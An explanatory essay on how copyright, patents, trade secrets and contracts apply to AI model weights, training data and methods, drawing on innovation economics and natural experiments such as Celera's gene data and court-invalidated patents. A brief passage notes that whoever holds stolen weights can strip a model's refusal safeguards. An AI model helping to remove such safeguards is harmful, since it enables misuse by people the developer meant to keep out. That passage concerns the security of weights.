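# How intellectual property in AI model weights and training data affects innovation, racing and safety

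## What is protected, by which rights, and why a race makes it matter

Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights over things others could easily copy, such as books, inventions and confidential know-how. In artificial intelligence (AI), these rights largely determine who may copy a model, study it, publish it or learn from the data behind it. Private contracts and secrecy determine much of the rest. Economists have long asked whether exclusive rights speed up innovation or slow it down. In AI, these rights may also affect safety. The leading companies compete hard, and some of their leaders warn that the technology may become dangerous. A rule that changes the pace of competition may also change how much care the companies take.

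### What a competitor could take

An AI model begins as an architecture, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs data through this structure and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the results. The final numbers are the model weights, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that law should treat weights, data, code and the other parts of an AI system separately. Separating them also makes sense when thinking about ownership, because a competitor gains something different from each part.

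The weights are the most obvious target for theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the weights as the end-product of that spending. A competitor with a copy avoids that cost. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, a rival could reuse a stolen model, train it further or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost". This is fair for development costs but too strong for running costs, since every answer from a large model takes computing time on expensive chips. Stolen weights also don't give a rival the means to make the next model.

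Training data is the text, images, code and human ratings from which a model learns. Much of it is open to everyone, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A competitor would gain from obtaining the private or licensed portion, and from knowing which material the developer kept, discarded or weighted more heavily. Developers guard even a description of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on what they disclose, found companies most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and what happens once people start using their models.

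Inference code runs a finished model, and training code produces one, so a competitor with the training code could repeat the process and perhaps improve on it. Training methods are the know-how around the code, such as the order in which to present the data, the settings that keep a large training run stable, and the ideas that failed. To a rival that already has chips and data, a good method may be worth more than a set of weights, because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. A method is also much easier to take from a company than weights, which are a very large file, because one person may be able to explain it to another in a conversation.

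The last category is outputs, the answers, images or programs that a model produces for its users. A developer cannot keep outputs secret because it sells them. A competitor can collect them in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) count distillation, like outright theft, as a threat to a developer's property, because the copier gets some of the model's abilities without paying what they cost to develop.

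### Copyright, patents, trade secrets and contract

Copyright covers original expression, such as the wording of a novel, a photograph or the text of a computer program. It arises automatically when the author records the work. In the United States and the European Union it generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a US work that employees create for their employer is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. All of these terms are many times longer than an AI model's commercial life. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts or methods, so a competitor may read a paper about a training method and write its own code to do the same thing. Someone who independently writes a similar program does not infringe either. In AI, copyright matters most for training data, much of which is other people's books, pictures and journalism. It is disputed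 whether model weights qualify for copyright at all.

Patents cover inventions that are new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. An inventor must apply for one, and if an examiner approves the claim, the patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. In return the inventor must explain the invention publicly, which *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes as disclosure "in exchange for a limited monopoly". A patent is the only one of these protections that works against independent invention, so a team that arrives at the same method on its own still infringes. So does a team that works the method out by taking a product apart. But a patent has force only in the country that granted it, and rivals may find a different method that does the same job. A training method also leaves few traces in the finished model, so the patent's owner may never find out who is using it. In 2014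 the US Supreme Court, in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, made it harder to patent software that amounts to an abstract idea. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) reports that a few years later, US examiners were initially rejecting more than 90% of AI-related applications.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection requires no application and has no fixed term, but it ends if the information becomes public. The law forbids obtaining the secret through theft, bribery or breach of confidence, while the main US and EU statutes expressly allow independent discovery and reverse engineering of a lawfully bought product. Unpublished weights, data mixtures and training methods can all qualify as trade secrets. Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies now bring trade secret suits against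 competitors and former employees partly because other protection for AI technology is limited (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

A contract can cover whatever its parties agree on, for as long as they agree, within limits that courts and statutes set. Developers use contracts such as staff confidentiality agreements, licences on downloadable weights, and terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Contracts can restrict conduct that no intellectual property right covers. For example, a customer might promise not to reverse engineer a product, which trade secret law alone would allow. But a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so if a customer breaks the terms and publishes a million model outputs, those terms ordinarily don't bind a stranger who finds them.

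A developer that relies on secrecy and contract has no claim against a rival that independently has the same idea a few months later. This will happen often in a field where many well-funded teams work on the same problems. Such protection gives the developer a lead (the distance between the most advanced developer and the next) that lasts only until others catch up by their own work.

### The incentive and the price of access

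The usual argument for exclusive rights starts from the gap between the cost of the first copy and the cost of the second. Suppose a model costs *F* to train and is worth *V* to everyone who will ever use it. Its maker captures only a share *a* of that value, which economists call appropriability. A maker who cares about money will train the model only if

*aV* > *F*.

Suppose a model costs $500 million to build and is worth $2 billion. If copying is easy and the maker can capture only 20% of the value, it expects $400 million and doesn't build the model. If exclusive rights raise the share to 30%, it expects $600 million and builds a model that would not otherwise exist.

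The cost falls on the people who want to build on the model. Say a medical software firm could turn it into a diagnostic tool that would bring in *v* = $10 million, after spending *c* = $7 million on its own development. With a licence fee of *L*, the firm proceeds only if

*v* − *c* > *L*,

so any fee of $3 million or more kills the tool. An owner who knew the firm's figures would charge slightly less than $3 million, and nothing would be lost. Owners rarely know such figures, and they may refuse outright to license a firm that could grow into a competitor. Stronger rights tend to raise *a* and *L* together. They encourage first inventions and discourage follow-on innovation, meaning later inventions or studies that build on a given earlier one. In AI nearly every product and a great deal of research is follow-on work of some kind, so the second effect could be large.

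Biotechnology has already gone through something similar. Calvin and Leung recount that court decisions in the 1990s let US companies patent a wider range of biological compounds and processes. Private investment then increased, but so did secrecy and ownership claims around what had previously counted as basic academic research. They do not try to say which effect was larger, and this episode alone is not enough to tell.

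They also point out that investment in AI grew enormously while it remained unclear whether AI inventions could be patented, and infer that patents are not necessary for innovation in the field. This inference doesn't extend to protection in general, because developers could still capture value by keeping things secret, and few rivals could afford the chips.

### From "patent and publish" to secrecy

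Calvin and Leung, writing at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to explain why Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and other large technology companies were collecting many AI patents while giving away software and presenting their research at open conferences. Google, Amazon and Facebook had even signed a 2014 brief to the Supreme Court that called abstract software patents a "plague".

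Companies held the patents for defence. A company that sues a rival with a large portfolio can expect a countersuit, and big companies sell so many products that each could find something to sue over. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013 and said that nobody could opt out of it. Companies also had commercial reasons to share research and tools. Researchers wanted to publish, and Apple, whose secretive culture made it hard to recruit them, started a machine learning journal in 2017. Google hoped that people who built on its free TensorFlow software would rent its computers to run the results.

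Calvin and Leung described three possible futures. Open research might continue under the patent stand-off, lawsuits might break out and drive companies into secrecy, or companies might pool their patents.

Defensive patenting survives mainly among older, larger companies. Samsung filed 682 AI patent applications in the United States in 2025, Google 671 and Microsoft 585, according to IFI Claims data in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI filed none. So several frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest current capability, have largely opted out of the system that Michel thought inescapable. This may hurt them in litigation. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company has sued Anthropic over patents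 on attention, a mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of its input to each other. Seven applications a year would do little to deter such suits, and even a large portfolio wouldn't deter a plaintiff that sells no products, because it has nothing that could infringe.

Free publication has declined too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them. The recruiting pressure that Calvin and Leung described may still exist. Researchers at the talent-data firm Zeki told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions as it was losing staff to rivals. But freedom to publish can hardly be the whole explanation, because the largest group of leavers, 25% over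 twelve months, went to Anthropic, which keeps its own weights and source code closed.

Some of the old openness remains, but it is selective. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, without publishing the weights. Three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). Muse Spark Open is therefore an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, whatever the licence says about use.

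The turn to secrecy resembles the second of the three futures, but it happened without the patent war that was supposed to cause it. Competition over very valuable models seems to have been enough. Copyright has also encouraged secrecy, in a way the 2020 paper did not consider. A developer that publishes its training data shows authors and publishers what it copied, which makes it easier to sue than a developer that keeps its data secret. Nobel and colleagues argue that this exposes open projects to litigation and shields closed ones.

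### Why faster is not always better

For most technologies, we could weigh incentive against access and prefer the intellectual property rule that yields more innovation. AI is harder because some of its possible harms depend on how fast developers move and who ends up with the results. Developers may race, cutting time or effort spent on safety to stay ahead of a competitor or catch up with one. Dangerous capabilities may also proliferate, spreading to more actors. A rule that promotes progress can make racing or proliferation worse, and a rule that slows progress can reduce them.

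Weights show the conflict most plainly. Easy access to them would help the medical software firm and academics who want to see how a model works, but it would also help people whom the developer meant to keep out. Developers use training and filters to make a model refuse or limit harmful uses, and many of these safeguards are in the weights themselves. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies reason to release models carefully. The report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so these warnings are forecasts. They are still a reason to want strong protection for the weights of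 a dangerous model, even where it slows follow-on work.

Secrecy about how developers test and build their models can make the public less safe. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon took a similar position. But two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another source, with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, said that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. The source is anonymous, but the account is easy to believe, because a description of how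 a company trained a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety information and part of how the model is made.

The effect of protection on racing is the least certain. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that the theft of weights would intensify a race, since it could erase years of advantage at once. On that view, protection reduces the pressure to race, because a developer with a secure lead can use some of it for testing. But protection also makes winning more valuable, which gives everyone behind the leader more reason to hurry.

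## How protecting a first invention helps or blocks the next

The conflict between rewarding a developer and giving others access is sharpest when innovation is cumulative, with each invention building on earlier ones. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Scotchmer, 1991) pointed out that economists had mostly studied inventions in isolation and so had missed part of the problem. An early inventor makes later inventions possible, but other people may earn the profit from them. If she expects none of that profit, she may not start, and the later inventions will not be made either. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) explains that research tools are the extreme case, because all of a tool's value may lie in what other people do with it.

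One remedy is to give the first inventor a claim on later profits, for example through a patent broad enough to cover improvements. But the second inventor also has costs to recover, and those profits have to pay both inventors.

### A worked example

Suppose a first invention costs 8 to develop and is worth 6 on its own. A second firm could then spend 7 on a follow-on worth 12. The two inventions together cost 15 and are worth 18, so developing both yields a net gain of 3.

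If the first inventor has no right over the follow-on invention, it would spend 8 to earn 6, so it doesn't start. The second firm then has nothing to build on.

Now suppose the first inventor has a right to block the follow-on, and the firms agree on a licence before the second firm spends its 7. The follow-on brings a gain of 12 − 7 = 5. If the firms split that gain equally, the first inventor earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5, which covers its cost of 8. The second firm keeps 2.5, and both inventions go ahead.

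The timing of the licence can affect whether either firm invests. Suppose the second firm asks for a licence only after doing its development work. It can't recover the 7 it has spent, so the firms bargain over the whole 12. An equal split gives the second firm 6, which is less than it spent. If it expects this, it won't start, and the first inventor, left with 6, won't either. Economists call this problem hold-up.

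The same right has a different effect if the first invention is worth 9 on its own. The first inventor then goes ahead with or without the right and gains 1. If there is no right over the follow-on invention, the second firm also goes ahead and gains 5, for a total gain of 6. If there is a right and the firms bargain over it late, its only effect is to deter the second firm, which leaves a total gain of 1.

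| Total gain to the two firms | First invention worth 6 alone | First invention worth 9 alone |
|---|---|---|
| No right over the follow-on | 0 | 6 |
| Right, with a licence agreed early | 3 | 6 |
| Right, with bargaining after the 7 is spent | 0 | 1 |

Protection helps when the first invention depends on the extra reward and firms can easily agree on licences early. When the first invention would be made anyway, a right over later work can at best move money from the second inventor to the first.

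Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, found that even with early licences, the first inventor generally can't collect all the profit from the later invention. Suppose the first invention costs 9 instead of 8, and its stand-alone value is again 6. A single firm making both inventions would compare a total value of 18 with a total cost of 16 and proceed. With two firms and an equal split, the first inventor would still earn only 8.5, less than its cost of 9, so it would not proceed. They concluded that patents should last longer when different firms make the successive steps, though customers would then pay monopoly prices for longer.

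### Why firms fail to agree

Gallini and Scotchmer cautiously argue for broad patents, but warn that the benefits "disappear if licensing fails". Their historical example is James Watt, who refused to license others to improve his steam engine. After his patents expired in 1800, there was a surge of inventions that the patents had held back.

An owner who is willing to license can still block useful work if it doesn't know the other firm's costs, as Bessen and Maskin (2009) showed in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*. In a variant of the example, the follow-on costs the second firm either 7 or 2, and only that firm knows which. The second firm can afford a fee of 5 in either case, but it can afford a fee of 10 only if its cost is 2. An owner who thinks there is a 75% chance of the low cost expects 7.5 from asking for 10 and 5 from asking for 5. It therefore asks for 10, and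 a quarter of the time a worthwhile follow-on doesn't happen. If the high cost were more likely than the low one, the owner would do better to ask for 5, and the follow-on would always go ahead. Bessen and Maskin's case against patents therefore depends on high-cost rivals being fairly rare.

In a 1998 *Science* article on biomedical patents, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg raised a different worry, which they called the tragedy of the anticommons. If many people own pieces of what a researcher needs, each can ask for a modest fee and the total can still be too high. For example, a project with a gain of 5 will not go ahead if four owners each ask for 1.5, because the fees total 6. According to *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, a review from nearly 16 years later, the problem had not appeared on any significant scale in biotechnology. It could still matter for AI training data, because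 one dataset may contain works by an enormous number of copyright owners.

### When copying speeds things up

Bessen and Maskin also argued that copying can increase innovation, and that even the firm whose work is copied may end up better off. In their model, each invention makes the next one possible, and innovation stops when nobody finds the next step. Two firms that take different research paths are more likely to find it than one.

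If a lone firm has a 50% chance of making each successive invention, it makes one on average before the chain stops. If a rival can copy each invention and do its own research, with an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the two firms succeeds 75% of the time, and together they make three inventions on average. If they share the value equally, each gets the value of 1.5 inventions instead of one. Research costs reduce this advantage, so the original firm gains only if the inventions are valuable enough to cover the cost of the extra research.

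The result also depends on how hard the firms compete on price and how much their methods differ. If competition leaves each firm with less than a third of the value of every invention, the original firm would be better off without rivals. If the firms' methods are so similar that together they succeed only 60% of the time, they average 1.5 inventions and each gets the value of 0.75. There is still more innovation than if the original firm were alone, but that firm is worse off. AI developers may be closer to this case than to the one where rivals help, since most large language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

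Bessen and Maskin assume that copying an invention takes specialised skills or equipment, or at least some time. Without these obstacles, copiers would immediately drive the inventor's revenue to zero, and the inventor would need some legal protection.

### What protects a firm without legal rights

In 1986 the economist David Teece set out a general theory of who profits from an invention. To turn an idea into a product people will buy, an inventor usually also needs what economists call complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, regulatory expertise or a trusted brand. In Joshua Gans's summary, the inventor profits if it can prevent some imitation and nobody else holds a key asset that it needs.

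Such assets can outlast legal rights by decades. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, cite synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after their formulation patents expired. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, adds that inventors can profit even from ideas they give away. For example, a mining company that finds a new way to reach difficult ore still gains from its own deposits when competitors copy the method. Copying also takes time, which gives the originator a head start.

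Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's theory to companies that train large general-purpose AI models. They thought patents did little to protect these models. They thought secrecy and the know-how engineers gain by training models did more, but expected both to weaken as engineers changed jobs. They expected complementary assets to last longer, and listed six: computing power, the infrastructure for serving users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model.

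A rival that copied Meta's model weights would still lack Meta's computing power. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a retail cost of roughly $10 billion. Distribution is also hard to copy. Google can build its model into the Chrome browser and Meta can build its own into WhatsApp, which gives each company an audience that a better model alone wouldn't bring.

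Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few firms would control the main models while newcomers mostly built applications on top of them. They seem right about the cost of entry, but they may understate how far a newcomer can get by bargaining for the assets it lacks. OpenAI obtained much of its computing power through a partnership with Microsoft, in return for a claim on its profits. This fits Teece's theory, since the owner of the scarce asset took a share of the reward. It also shows that a new developer can reach the frontier without owning that asset.

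### What the Llama leak showed

In early 2023 Meta began accepting requests for access to Llama, a language model. About a week later, someone posted its weights online. Within a month, outside developers had trained versions that followed instructions and compressed the model to run on ordinary devices. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of 2023 were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

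Access to Llama's leaked weights led to a great deal of follow-on work, but it did not stop people from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This supports the view that complementary assets can stand in for legal rights. But Meta wasn't selling Llama, so the episode is only weak evidence about what a developer would lose if its main product leaked.

Complementary assets protect a developer's profits, but they don't prevent misuse. A leaked internal Google memo said that outsiders were doing things with $100 that Google struggled to do with $10 million. People with harmful aims could work just as cheaply. The safety case for guarding weights therefore holds even where a developer could make money without legal rights.

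### Early and late bargains in AI

If leading developers already profit from their computing power and distribution, their position resembles the case where the first invention is worth 9 on its own. Stronger rights over follow-on work would then lead to few additional models. A small laboratory without those assets could be in the other position, where copying by a larger firm might remove its reason to invest.

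Licensing conditions also vary. An application maker can usually buy access to a model at a posted price before it starts building, which is an early licence of the kind that works in the example. But unless the contract fixes future prices, the model's developer can raise them once the application maker has spent money adapting its product, so the two firms end up bargaining late. A firm that wants to train a competing model on a model's outputs may be unable to get a licence.

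*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer and an application maker over two periods. The developer sets a fee and chooses how open to be, where openness includes documentation, tools and access to weights. The application maker then adapts the model for its users. In the second period, the application maker can switch to a rival developer's model.

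Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but some of the published material also helps the application maker adapt the rival's model later. Experience with the first model works in the opposite direction, because in the basic version of the theory it doesn't carry over. The application maker stays if

*kQ* ≥ *η*,

where *Q* is how much its users used the first model, *k* is how strongly that use lowers later adaptation costs, and *η* is how open the developer was at the start.

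When *k* is small, keeping the customer costs too much, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. At intermediate values, it still charges a high fee but restricts openness to make switching harder. When *k* is large, it cuts the fee and makes the model more open again, because heavy use gives the customer a good reason to stay.

A law that requires full openness can backfire in this last case, an effect that Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period. With their illustrative values and *k* at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The application maker's adaptation effort falls from about 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare falls by about 3%.

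With the same values, the trap exists in the model only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of a range that starts at zero. Below that interval, compulsory openness raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if the application maker's experience carries over to the rival's model.

Xu and colleagues assume that both models already exist and have fixed capabilities, so their result doesn't show whether compulsory openness would discourage developers from training better ones. Bostrom thought such a rule could speed up or slow down progress. Developers might invest less if they expected to keep less of the value, but researchers would also duplicate less work and learn more from each other. He was somewhat more confident that a single developer could speed up progress by choosing to share its basic research, since this leaves the rules for everyone else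 unchanged. But he noted that free research could still displace some of the work other firms would have funded.

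## What natural experiments show about patents, copyright and later innovation

Economic theory can't settle whether protecting an invention helps or hinders the work that follows it. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) reviewed the models and concluded that "anything can happen". An intellectual property right can even help later inventors, by letting its owner choose which of them does the work. Suppose a follow-on invention costs 10 to develop and is worth 12, but only one firm can win that value. If two firms both try, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose 4. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, each firm therefore invests only a third of the time, and there is a 44% chance that neither does. An owner who licensed only one firm would avoid this. Only evidence can show whether such benefits outweigh the harm done when licensing deals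 fail.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the amount of later work on protected and unprotected inventions can mislead, because people are more likely to protect inventions that look valuable, and valuable inventions also attract more people who want to build on them. The comparison could show more later work on protected inventions even if protection was holding that work back. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found this problem when they studied patents on human genes, where the genes that ended up with patents had looked more valuable than the others before anyone patented them.

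Economists try to avoid the problem by using natural experiments, in which something unrelated to an invention's value determines whether it has protection. For example, a patent may survive a lawsuit partly because of which judges happened to hear the case.

Most researchers measure later innovation by counting the papers or patents that cite the original work. This measure is rough because inventors don't patent every improvement, and a patent may cite earlier work that its inventor didn't use. Some researchers count products instead, which works well in the few fields where they can link a product to a particular invention.

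### Celera's genes and patented genes

The human genome made a good test because scientists can name and count its roughly 28,000 genes, and different genes came under different rules. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999 and released a draft in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project hadn't yet sequenced. By 2003 the public project had sequenced those too, which made them free for anyone to use.

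In the meantime, Celera protected its data by contract. Anyone could look at the data or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies knew the data would soon be free but signed up anyway because, according to Celera's leader, Craig Venter, "they didn't want to wait for it".

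Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| Share with a known or suspected effect on a trait | 40% | 56% | 13 points |
| Share with a well-established effect on a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.4 points |
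| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.3 points |

The adjustment accounts for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001 and for the gene's location in the genome. It is needed because part of the public project first targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left Celera with a less promising set. The adjustment removes more than two-thirds of the gap in publications and almost half of the gap in diagnostic tests, but some gap remains on every measure.

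Williams also followed each gene over time, which avoids comparing promising genes with unpromising ones. Publications on Celera's genes rose in the first year after protection ended and stayed higher.

A further test used only Celera's own genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict when it was sequenced. Scientists were soon publishing about as much each year on the later group as on the earlier one, but they continued to know less about what the later genes did. The extra year of protection seems to have prevented a year of research that nobody made up. *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), suggests this may be because each discovery about a gene makes the next one cheaper, so a gene that starts late stays behind.

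Williams puts the overall effect at 20% to 30% less research and product development, but the individual estimates vary more widely. With the full adjustment, Celera's genes had about 12% fewer publications, while the test that followed genes over time implies a 45% reduction.

Scientists put off by Celera's terms may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera entered the race. If Celera entered because it hoped to profit, getting every gene two years sooner could easily outweigh the research lost on 6% of them. Williams therefore concludes only that a government might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and release the data, not that Celera did more harm than good.

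Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that, on average, later research and product development were about the same whether or not a gene was patented. They compared equally promising genes that differed in patent status because the US patent office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners, some of whom are much stricter than others. The data ruled out a fall in later innovation of 10% or more, which probably all 200 economists at the presentation of an early version would have predicted, according to Digitopoly's blog post *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?*

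The most likely reason for the difference is that a patent publishes the invention, while Celera's contract controlled access to the data. Scientists could read a patented sequence without asking anyone, but they had to accept Celera's terms before seeing its data, and those terms could be unclear. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Williams also cites surveys in which biomedical researchers changed their projects when they couldn't get materials, data or software.

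Companies had other reasons to avoid Celera's genes. To ask for a licence, a firm had to reveal its idea to Celera, which made gene-based products itself and might develop the idea first. Firms also seem to have negotiated most licences after paying for development, which exposed them to hold-up.

Gene patents may be less harmful than most patents. A reader of the Digitopoly post pointed out that they are specific, so a scientist can find out fairly easily whether a patent covers a particular gene. In many other fields, patents are so vague that a small company can't tell which ones apply until a court decides.

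### Patented discoveries and engineered mice

Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2007) studied 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. A patent often arrives years after the paper, so the same discovery is free to use at first and protected later. Murray and Stern compared citations to each paper before and after the patent with citations to similar papers that had no patent. Citations fell by roughly 10% to 20% after the grant. Galasso and Schankerman give a higher range of 20% to 40% for this study and Williams's together. Some of the fall may not be lost research, because a scientist worried about a lawsuit could keep using a method but stop citing it.

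*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) examines a change in the opposite direction. The chemical company DuPont controlled rights over some genetically engineered mice useful in medical research. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academics use the mice on easier terms. Williams reports that citations to papers on the affected mice then rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers on other engineered mice. The new work was also more varied. DuPont kept its patents throughout, so easier terms were enough to produce the increase.

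### Patents that judges struck down

All of these studies concern biomedicine. Galasso and Schankerman covered every field of technology by studying the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the judges differ a great deal. The one least inclined to strike down patents voted to do so in 24% of cases, and the one most inclined did so in 76%. If the three judges on a case vote against the patent with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the chance that a majority strikes it down is

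*f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ + *f*₁*f*₂(1 − *f*₃) + *f*₁(1 − *f*₂)*f*₃ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂*f*₃.

A panel of three judges who each vote against patents 30% of the time would strike down about 22% of them, compared with about 65% if each judge did so 60% of the time. Galasso and Schankerman estimated each judge's tendency from their other cases, and used it to isolate the part of each result that came from the chance assignment of judges.

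Galasso and Schankerman applied this method to 1,357 decisions and counted how often other firms' patents cited each disputed patent over the next five years. Inventors must still cite a relevant patent after a court strikes it down, so the legal change doesn't affect the count directly. A conventional comparison showed no link between losing a patent and later citations, probably because owners fight hardest for patents on the most promising technology, which would attract many citations anyway. After correcting for this, they found that striking down a patent raised citations by about 50%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 120%.

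The timing suggests that new firms were entering. Citations didn't rise until two years after the decision, whereas publicity from the court case would have raised them sooner. They also didn't rise when the patent was more than 15 years old and close to expiry. Only about a fifth of the increase could have come from firms switching from similar patented technologies to the newly free one.

The effect varied widely between fields. After courts invalidated patents, citations to them rose by 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. The electronics figure is doubtful, because the effect was not statistically significant when Galasso and Schankerman analysed that field alone. They found no clear effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. In the fields with large effects, a product tends to contain many patented parts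 with different owners, so a new firm may need several licences. Counts of real products gave similar results. Firms applied to sell more new devices after courts invalidated patents on medical instruments, but clinical trials did not clearly increase after courts invalidated drug patents.

The whole effect came from small firms building on patents that large firms had lost. Small firms' citations to those patents rose by about 520%, though the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from roughly 50% to 2,500%. A firm with only a handful of patents has little to trade in a dispute, whereas large firms can usually trade licences or threaten a countersuit.

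The patents that reach this court are unusually valuable, so the average patent probably blocks less later innovation. When a court strikes down one patent, other inventors still expect to get patents. Abolishing patents would remove that expectation, push research towards things firms can keep secret, and make it harder for small firms to attract investors. Galasso and Schankerman therefore argue for making licensing easier in the fields where it fails, rather than weakening patents across the board.

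### Reprinted books and scanned magazines

Copyright leaves ideas free, but it can hold back science by making the books that contain those ideas expensive. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. According to a Cato Institute brief by the economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser, each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again, and this broke the copyright owner's monopoly.

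Biasi and Moser (2021) used the programme in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* to test whether weaker copyright increased later research. They tracked citations to 283 German chemistry and mathematics books between 1920 and 1970 (NBER, *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*, 2018). They compared these with citations to Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights the US had no reason to seize. They also compared English-language authors with other authors citing the same book, since the cheap reprints mainly helped English-language authors (American Economic Association).

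Book prices fell by 25% and citations rose by 67%, according to Biasi and Moser's own summary, quoted in Boing Boing (2018). In their 2018 working paper, they found that lower prices put the books into more American libraries, including those of poorer institutions, and that citations rose most in the places that gained copies. They also found more new PhDs and patents using the books' contents. Scientists had never needed permission to use the ideas, so the obstacle had been the price of a copy.

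Wartime seizure is an unusual way to weaken copyright. The books had already been written, and their authors couldn't have foreseen losing their American rights. The study is therefore good evidence about the cost of access, but it provides little evidence about whether authors would keep writing if they expected such losses.

Abhishek Nagaraj (2018), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, studied how Wikipedia editors reused old issues of the magazine *Baseball Digest*, which Google Books had scanned and made free for everyone to read. Only the issues from before 1964 were out of copyright. Editors reused more material from these issues than from later ones, and the difference came from pictures rather than text. An editor can restate a player's statistics in new words, but can't do that with a photograph. Copyright therefore limited the reuse of material that people had to copy exactly, even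 though access was free.

### Why the results differ

Whether an intellectual property right exists explains little about later innovation. On average, gene patents had no measurable effect on it. Striking down drug patents made no clear difference either, even though they should be among the easiest to enforce. Research using DuPont's patented mice increased while the patents were still in force.

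The terms of access seem to matter more. Later work suffered when people had to negotiate a deal or pay a high price for the material, and when small firms needed permission from large ones. This fits the theory that a right does no harm as long as the parties can agree on a licence in time. But comparing Celera's protection with gene patents doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the two also differed in length, price and legal form.

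Nearly all of these studies measure how much a patent or copyright hinders later innovation once the first invention exists. They don't show whether the inventor needed that right to start, so they can't establish that weaker rights would produce more innovation overall.

### Which conditions hold in AI

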